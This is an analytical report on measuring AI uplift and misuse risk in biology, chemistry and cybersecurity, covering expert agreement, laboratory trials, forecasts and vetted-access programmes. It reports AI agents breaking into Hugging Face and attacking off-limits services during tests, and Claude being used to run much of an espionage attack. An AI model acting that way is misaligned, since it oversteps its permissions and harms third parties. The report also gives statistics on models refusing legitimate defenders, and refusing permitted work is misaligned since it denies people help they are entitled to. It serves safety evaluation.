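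GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, also judged the same items. It ranked them in roughly the same order as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.78 for the conversations and 0.63 for the answers, but its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher, respectively. The answers averaged 60 from the judge and 42 from the experts, so a company that blocked anything above 50 would block the average answer if it used the judge's scores but allow it if it used the experts'. The judge's higher scores made the models look better at resisting an attacker than the experts thought they were, but also made their answers look more dangerous. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

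The experts' ICCs are high partly because the cases range from safe to unsafe. The model judge rated 31 of the conversations safe, 11 borderline and 8 unsafe, and experts can easily agree that a flat refusal is safer than a full answer. Some benchmarks remove disputed cases altogether. For example, *BioTIER* (2026), a set of 542 biology prompts, includes only prompts that its expert reviewers approved by consensus. That is sensible for a test that needs an answer key, but agreement on such prompts is weak evidence of agreement on requests that reviewers find hard.

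Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, deliberately chose hard cases. They used four real projects from iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer organisms. The projects had raised some concern but were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous, and none involved a pathogen or toxin on the official US lists. Eighteen experienced reviewers of dual-use research took part, and 8 to 11 of them assessed each project. They all answered questions adapted from US government guidance before rating the overall risk from 1 to 5.

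On two of the four projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible levels. Greene and colleagues had expected experts to vary less than the 49 synthetic biology students who did the same exercise, because experts share more knowledge. They found no sign that experts varied less, although with so few reviewers they could easily have missed a modest difference. The guidance questions also seem to have had little effect. The students rated each project before and after answering them, and on average their ratings did not change.

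These reviewers worked alone, could not question the project teams, and saw only edge cases. Greene and colleagues accept that these conditions probably make experts look more divided than they are in practice, where committees discuss projects together. But edge cases are the ones a company would send to an expert.

### From how dangerous to what to do

Experts who agree about a hazard may still disagree about how to respond to it. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, a study of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, five experts working independently agreed on the risk category of all 20 test cases. But they all chose the same one of four referral options in only 11 cases, with a kappa of about 0.57.

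The three experts in *FUSE* also gave each item a verdict, which for the conversations was safe, borderline or unsafe. Kappa for the verdicts was 0.71 on the conversations and 0.68 on the answers, lower than the ICCs for the scores. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but a drop is to be expected because a verdict can turn a small difference in scores into a disagreement. Experts who scored an answer 48 and 52, for example, would give it different verdicts if the cutoff were 50.

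The iGEM reviewers also had to recommend action. Greene and colleagues offered them eight measures, from extra training to stopping the project. Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the measures. They agreed more often (81%) about modifying or stopping a project, mostly because few experts recommended either. On the other, milder measures they agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if each had decided by coin toss.

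Even rare votes to stop a project could matter. Two of eight experts wanted to stop a plan to protect crops with a helpful virus spread by insects. US policy requires review committees of at least five people. If a quarter of all experts would want to stop the plan, the chance that a randomly chosen committee of five includes none of them is (1 − 2/8)⁵, or about 24%. Two universities could then reach different decisions on similar projects because of who happened to be on their committees. Discussion wouldn't necessarily help, because people who already agree tend to become surer of their view when they talk it over.

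Deciding what to do is harder partly because it depends on facts outside the request, such as how many people would try to misuse the answer. Experts disagree widely about these facts too. The iGEM reviewers' estimates of how much synthetic biology research could be of dual-use concern ranged from 3% to 100%. Crystal Boddie and colleagues surveyed 59 experts on the threat of bioweapons and also found wide disagreement, according to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*. The decision also depends on the value of the legitimate work that a restriction would delay, and on how much risk is worth accepting for it.

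The evidence that permission is harder to agree on than severity is indirect, because none of these studies asked the same experts to grade a set of chatbot requests for severity and then decide which ones to answer. The iGEM reviewers disagreed about risk as well as about measures. But their risk rating combined the potential harm from misuse with its likelihood, and estimating those takes much more guesswork than looking up how strictly a substance is controlled.

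### A split vote on bird flu

By 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. Their papers, submitted to *Science* and *Nature*, went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board advises the US government and, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes, had no legal power over publication.

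In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) voted unanimously against publishing either Kawaoka's or Fouchier's paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board would accept versions that left out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Two months later, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revisions.

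Between December and March, the board's members received clearer manuscripts, advice from flu specialists, unpublished epidemiological data and security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). They also ran into a practical problem. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good way to pass the withheld details to the people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job. A member could therefore have found Fouchier's paper just as worrying in March as in December and still have voted to publish it, because the plan to share the details selectively had fallen through.

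The 18 voters had the full text and the same briefings, so their split over Fouchier's paper can't be due to some having seen less. CTV News reports that the majority thought nobody could misuse the information in the near term. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that Michael Osterholm, who voted against, thought the revised manuscripts were "immediately and directly enabling" for anyone who wanted to repeat the work. He also worried about accidents, and believed an earlier flu strain had escaped from a Russian laboratory in the 1970s.

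This was partly a disagreement about values, since members had to weigh the benefits to public health against a small chance of disaster. But how quickly another laboratory could reproduce the virus from the paper is a question of fact. The safest way to answer it would be to ask people who had tried something similar, and the board had already consulted flu specialists. Watching someone attempt it would have been more informative, but the board was trying to prevent such attempts.

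### Why agreement is not accuracy

Kappa and the ICC measure how much judges agree with one another, so experts who all make the same mistake score as high as experts who are all correct. The board voted unanimously against publishing Kawaoka's paper in full in December and unanimously in favour in March. Both votes may have been reasonable given what its members knew at the time, but they could not have told from the unanimity of the first vote that they would soon change their minds.

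Shared influences can also make judges agree, even when they are wrong. Godbold's second and third evaluators had read the first one's opinion. AI models learn from much of the same text, which may give them the same blind spots. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), five models labelled prompts about malicious code and reached a kappa of 0.876, higher than the biosecurity experts' kappa for their verdicts in *FUSE*. Jin and colleagues point out that agreement between model judges doesn't establish that they agree with human experts or with any independent ground truth. Close agreement among the people who judge alignment research wouldn't show that the research was sound either.

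Disagreement is more informative than agreement, at least when there is a right answer. The two experts who split on 30 of 100 requests make at least 30 mistakes between them in 200 judgements, because exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree. Their average accuracy therefore can't be higher than 85%. Their agreement on the other 70 requests puts no lower limit on it, because they could both be wrong about any number of those. To find out how many, someone would have to measure the uplift that the answers give.

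## Can the real uplift behind a judgement be measured?

An expert who wants to block an answer is predicting that it would let somebody succeed who would otherwise fail. Researchers can't test that prediction on a real attack, but they can test it on a harmless version of one. They give one group an AI model and another the usual alternatives, set both the same task, and count how many people in each group finish.

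If a share *p₁* of the first group succeeds and a share *p₀* of the second, the uplift is *p₁* − *p₀*. Many studies also report the risk ratio, *p₁*/*p₀*, but the difference is usually the better guide to danger because it shows how many more people could succeed. A model that raises success from 1% to 3% has a risk ratio of 3 but adds only two successes per hundred people, while one that raises it from 40% to 60% has a ratio of just 1.5 but adds twenty.

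### How the design shapes the answer

Most trials let the control group use the internet, because almost any chatbot would look powerful beside a control group with no help. This comparison shows what AI adds to a search engine, but not what a new model adds to the AI models people already have. The uplift over existing models would presumably be smaller, and neither of the two main trials published in 2026 measured it.

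Uplift is hard to detect when a task is too easy or too hard. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight people followed fairly basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to help. On a very hard task, nearly everyone fails with or without the model, and even a large trial may produce only a handful of successes to compare.

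A trial's result also depends on who judges success. In other trials, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans had fewer critical failures. But biodefence experts graded the plans, so this result relies on the same kind of expert judgement we want to check. Laboratory work largely avoids this problem, because an instrument can count living cells or read a DNA sequence regardless of what anyone expected.

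Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for the planning trials, so the trials measured what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. A reviewer needs to know this when deciding whether to block an answer. A trial with the safeguards on measures the product as the public gets it, and a low result may only mean that the model refused a lot.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76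 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand, and neither could email or message anyone for help.

Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The instructions gave the goal of each task but no method, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

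| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Risk ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, near-full attendance only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if the models made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

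The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, though two more successes would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish, about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore gives little support to the claim that AI doesn't help novices at all, although it counts against the very large effect they had planned for.

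Cell culture, where many more people succeeded, shows some sign of uplift. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference is statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session, and Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

They also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the end of the DNA task. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps come in sequence and anyone who reaches the fifth has already passed the first four. A statistical model that accounts for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

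Finally, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but the estimate is probably the most useful single number from the trial. It suggests a modest benefit, though there may be none, and an increase above about 2.6-fold is unlikely for these models and this kind of user.

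### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the weak result is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire at the bench and find hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

The pattern across tasks fits less well. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on manual skill and close observation. They helped less with assembling DNA, even though the first part of that task, choosing the right pieces and a method for joining them, can be done entirely on a computer.

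Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct DNA pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

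The models had often given bad advice, and the novices didn't know enough to notice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. If so, repeating the trial could show more uplift. We can't tell how much more, because some people who picked the wrong pieces might have failed at the lab work anyway.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The control group's results partly support this, since more than half the group learned to keep cells alive from the internet alone. But inexperience still stopped most of the group, at least over eight weeks. Only five of the 76 people managed all three core tasks, even with the materials and equipment provided.

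### Novices who outscored experts

A study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found much larger uplift on computer-based tasks. The researchers worked at or with Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI models and with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did one long coding task each, either with AI models or with only the internet.

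With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), and is always further from 1 than the ratio of the accuracies.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, where they scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

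The comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, while the novices had ample time. The written results also rest on only ten people, and some participants had tested language models before. These limitations do not account for the gap between novices with AI and novices without it, which was large on nearly every test.

The one clear exception was a long virology problem on which the two groups scored about the same, 53% with AI and 58% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the uplift, since the models would have helped mainly by finding that paper.

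The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI help, so giving a non-expert an AI assistant may not make them a good judge. The novices were also badly overconfident. When they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without.

In the study's most quoted finding about safeguards, Scale AI reports that nearly 90% of participants indicated no meaningful barriers to getting sensitive information. The paper's figure counts everyone who gave "no indication of difficulty", which includes anyone who didn't bring the subject up. It doesn't show how many of the participants' questions the safeguards should have blocked.

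### How both results can be true

Zhang and colleagues measured whether a novice could submit the right answer, which the model could write for them, whereas Hong and colleagues measured whether a novice could make something work. A novice who copies a wrong answer into a test loses only that mark, but one who starts from the wrong pieces of DNA may spend weeks on an experiment that can't succeed.

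In a hypothetical project with three stages, a novice has a 50% chance of passing each of the first two and a 10% chance of passing the last. The chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5%. A model that raises the chance of passing each of the first two stages to 80% but doesn't help with the last raises the chance of finishing to 6.4%. In groups the size of Hong's, about two novices would finish without the model and about five with it, and nobody could distinguish that difference from luck.

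Test questions are also clearer than the problems that come up in a laboratory. Experts write the questions in the correct technical terms, while a novice with a failing experiment may not know what to ask. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, similarly says that benchmarks built on charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary lab work.

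So a model's high score on a virology test doesn't measure how much it helps a beginner. The laboratory trial also doesn't show that the advice was useless, because the participants may not yet have been able to use much of it.

### What the trials leave out

No trial can measure success at the catastrophic task itself, because attempting it would be too dangerous. Hong's participants worked with a harmless virus, did the stages separately, and had a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention, but could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and ask a friend for help.

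Both of the 2026 trials studied novices, but the scientists in the biology cases from Anthropic's September threat report had training. A trained user can ask better questions and spot more of the model's mistakes. An organiser of the laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is to design something new, and the work would need closer supervision.

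The age of the models also limits what the laboratory trial can show. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants received two of them part-way through, but the published results still describe AI as it stood in mid-2025.

If laboratories run by AI agents become common, trials of how well beginners do lab work by hand, such as pipetting, will be less useful for judging who is dangerous. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a system in Shanghai whose AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its breakdowns, and nobody has measured what a novice could do with it.

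### What the experts predicted

Where trials aren't possible, companies and governments have to rely on forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

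Most of them thought AI wouldn't do that until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The conditional forecasts also seem inconsistent. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly lower than the figure for doing well on a written test, even though the first development should be far more alarming. The experts thought that strong safeguards on models and screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the 1.25% back down to 0.4%. The direction of these forecasts is believable, but it would be a mistake to base policy on the exact numbers.

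The laboratory trial gave researchers a rare chance to check experts' forecasts against an outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how 77 forecasters estimated the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. The figures below are medians.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
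| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, although with only 17 virologists the gap between the groups could partly be chance. They predicted that novices would do several times better than the novices actually did, perhaps because people who have worked in a laboratory for years forget how hard it was to start. This is a problem for any system that asks virologists whether an answer would get a beginner past a real obstacle.

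The virologists' forecasts look better as a ratio, however. Their two medians imply that AI would raise success by about a third, a smaller relative effect than the superforecasters expected and close to the 1.32-fold increase that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks from their pooled data. The comparison is rough because a ratio of medians isn't the median ratio and the pooled estimate is very uncertain. Still, the virologists seem to have been wrong mainly about novices, and they may have judged fairly well how much the models added.

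The same forecasters disagreed widely about overall risk. When Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The median was again 0.3%, even though AI had by then passed the virology milestone that the earlier panel had linked to a risk of 1.5%. The later panel was made up of different people and answered a slightly broader question, so the result does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. But the later panel was evidently less worried by the milestone than the earlier panel's forecast would suggest.

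After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts too, so we can't attribute the convergence to the trial alone.

One reason the results moved people so little is that technical success is only part of the risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker by combining several numbers:

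- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus
- how many of those the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- how many would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to spread

A laboratory trial bears mainly on the second number. Righetti, who also worked on Hong's trial, models what would happen if AI let another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly risk would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), though the ranges overlap heavily. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 0.6% for the scenario with AI. Better trials could narrow these ranges somewhat, but they can't measure how many people would want to try.

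### What a trial costs, and what it buys

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session. Comparable sums have gone into biology benchmarks that models surpassed within months, so money is not the main difficulty. METR thinks too few people can run such a trial, and proposes one about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. That works only where a company can tighten its safeguards after a release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot respond to a worrying result by tightening the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

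A trial measures the average effect of a very large number of answers. Participants in the AI group of Hong's trial each sent about 23 prompts a day, or tens of thousands in total over the summer. The trial shows roughly how much all that help benefited them, but a reviewer judging a single request needs to know how much one answer would help.

The transcripts can bring researchers closer to observing what an individual answer did for the person who received it. Rodriguez and colleagues came about as near as anyone has by tracing failures to particular pieces of wrong advice. Their analysis appeared in November 2026, more than 14 months after the trial ended. That is much too slow to settle a live request, but the analysis could correct the assumptions experts bring to the next one, such as how far a beginner gets without help.

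## Are cybersecurity requests easier to judge than biological or chemical ones?

Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory work to see whether AI models helped novices. In cybersecurity, checking whether a model's technical help works can take minutes. A reviewer who doubts an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) can run it against a copy of the software on an isolated computer, then wipe the computer and try again.

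The reviewer can't test whether the requester has permission to use the exploit. A penetration tester and an intruder may send identical requests. A request can therefore be easy to check on one point and impossible to check on another, and the easy points differ between cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone test whether the help works? | Yes, on a copy of the target | Partly, with harmless stand-ins | Partly, with harmless stand-ins |
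| How fast? | Often minutes | Days to months | Hours to days in a working laboratory |
| How safely? | Safely, if the test system is really isolated | Not with dangerous pathogens | Not with the most toxic compounds |
| Does the public record show AI-assisted harm? | Yes for theft and extortion, less for spying | Hardly | Hardly |
| Do legitimate and hostile work look alike? | Often, and permission makes the difference | Often, and purpose makes the difference | Rarely for banned weapons agents, often for everything else |

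### What tests and victims can show

Cybersecurity benchmarks can check most answers automatically. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes several. In ExploitGym, which has 898 real flaws, a model must retrieve a secret string to prove that its exploit works. In CyberGym, the model must make a program crash, and the crash counts only if the repaired version survives the same input. If the repaired version crashes too, the model may have found a different flaw.

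Cybersecurity still requires some judgement. ExploitGym relies on a model to judge whether the exploit used the intended flaw. A failure is also less informative than a success. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws it includes can be exploited in the way the test requires, so a model that fails may have been given an impossible task.

Testing is safe only while the isolation holds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running in the company's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, while working on an assigned task. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) describes the test that OpenAI built in response. The test gives a model a difficult task in an environment with poorly protected services that are off limits. Without any safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those services in 5.51% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6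 Cyber, did so in 0.07%. When GPT-6 Cyber was given safety instructions, OpenAI saw no violations.

That result is easy to score because the test's designers decided in advance what was off limits. The Hugging Face break-in also means a reviewer of cybersecurity work can't treat the user as the only possible source of harm.

Harm to victims can also show what a cybersecurity request was for. Anthropic's September threat report describes criminals, suspected affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters, who used Claude while stealing data from companies. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. This made their purpose clear, whereas the intent in the report's biology cases stayed unknown. Spies leave less evidence because they try to keep their victims from noticing.

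### Where chemistry's lists run out

Reviewers can judge some chemistry requests by checking lists of controlled substances. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Those on the first have few or no peaceful uses, so a reviewer can refuse a request to make one without knowing much about the user. Li and colleagues' graders came to agree so closely by looking up this sort of regulation.

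The lists are less help with industrial chemicals. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is on the third schedule, and manufacturers use large amounts of it to make plastics. Chlorine, which armies used in the same war, is not on any schedule, and water companies use it every day. Questions about synthesis or precursors, the compounds chemists use to make other compounds, can be even harder to judge, because similar steps may lead to a medicine, a pesticide or a poison. The lists can also be out of date. Governments agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to the first schedule in 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England.

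The treaty covers these gaps by counting any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. That works as law, but a reviewer who follows it again has to judge what the chemical is for.

Technical success is somewhat easier to confirm in chemistry than in biology, because instruments can often identify a finished compound quickly. But someone has to make the compound first, and the treaty allows only a few approved facilities to make the most dangerous ones. There is also little public evidence about how people misuse AI for chemistry. Chemical weapons are not among the seven areas of harm covered in Anthropic's September report, although two of its biology cases involved toxins.

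### The same request from a different account

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how four set-ups responded to the same prompt, a request for a tool to get past a protection on stored browser data, without specifying whose computer it was for. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol refused, both with and without its outer filters, and so did an older cybersecurity model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved users can use, answered. Since the prompt was the same, OpenAI was relying on its checks of the user to make up for the missing information.

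Those checks belong to Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security work, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general-purpose models for defensive jobs such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research, including penetration testing. Applicants for either tier must verify their identity, make legal attestations and accept monitoring. OpenAI said individual members would also need hardware security keys from September 2026.

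OpenAI first offers its newest models to a smaller group. When it launched GPT-6 Cyber in November, it admitted only selected Red customers and by default required their API requests to come from approved networks. In December it announced GPT-6.2 Cyber, offering early access to eligible customers but giving no date for general release, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026).

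The safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In October the company reorganised the programme into three tiers, all of which give vetted professionals its most capable models with fewer filters. Applicants give details about themselves and their organisation, describe their work, and attest to the security controls for their tier. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* says that people who apply as individuals, such as independent researchers, can get only the Defense tier. Everyday secure programming needs no verification.

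These checks establish who is asking and what they have promised, but not whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. Being hired by one company doesn't give a tester permission to break into another's systems. A good professional record doesn't prove permission either. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

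Permission should still be easier to check than a scientist's purpose, because the system's owner can confirm it. An AI company could ask for that confirmation before helping with a test on a live system. But researchers often study software on their own machines, where there is no outside owner to ask, and they could later use what they learn on somebody else's.

Monitoring also has a drawback for defenders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some members feared that they would be training a competitor to their own businesses (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). OpenAI then said that members could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

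### How often models refuse defenders

In summer 2026, the leading models were refusing requests from many cyber defenders at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI measured how often its own models completed requests for advanced security work, the kind models are most likely to refuse.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
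| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the outer filters, yet it raised completions by only half a percentage point. Nearly all the refusals remained, and these came from the model itself. In biology, by contrast, Wintermute and colleagues found that the providers' filters caused most of the refusals. A company that wants to help defenders with cybersecurity work has to retrain the model as well as loosen the filter.

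The figures are a poor measure of over-refusal, though. OpenAI chose advanced requests, so the results are little guide to the routine defensive work for which it recommends Blue. More importantly, a refusal is a mistake only if the person asking was entitled to an answer, and the text of the request isn't enough to establish that. GPT-5.6-Cyber would presumably complete requests just as readily for an intruder who got into Daybreak Red, so the 95% completion rate is good only to the extent that the vetting works.

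### Scoring accounts instead of requests

Anthropic also tries to judge the risk of a whole account. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The score runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts: the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact.

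Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Their example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with an AI coding tool. Suppose, for illustration, that each part runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally, and that this user scores 0 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.6 for impact. Multiplying gives 0 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0, so the case would register as no risk. Averaging gives (0 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.5.

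The other example is someone who openly means harm and builds working malware, but has no known victim. Multiplication would hide this case too, just when catching it would be most useful. The drawback of addition is that the score no longer predicts whether an attack will succeed, and instead ranks cases by how much attention they deserve.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The signs investigators usually rely on were weak guides to the score. For example, the number of techniques an actor used had a correlation of only 0.27 with it. An espionage campaign that scored the maximum of 100 used 30 techniques, but several low-risk actors used more. The campaign stood out because its operators had built a system in which Claude carried out much of the attack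 by itself.

Anthropic had already judged all 832 accounts malicious, and it picked them because it had enough detail to analyse. The study therefore can't show how an honest penetration tester would score. Such a tester might get as much help from the model as an attacker, with as much potential impact, and only the threat part of the score would distinguish them. That part depends on what investigators know about the person, so the score organises their judgement about intent without replacing it. Anthropic now blocks clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, and sends higher-risk dual-use work to its verification programme.

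### Mythos Preview and the disputed gain

Even when tests establish what a model can do, people may disagree about how much difference it makes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, called it a leap in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported. Wiblin was "50/50" on the title question of *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

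Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed two skills separately. One was developing exploits for known flaws. Combining about fifteen benchmarks of this skill, Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were using results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests.

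The evidence on finding new flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the work, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws with almost any good tool. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

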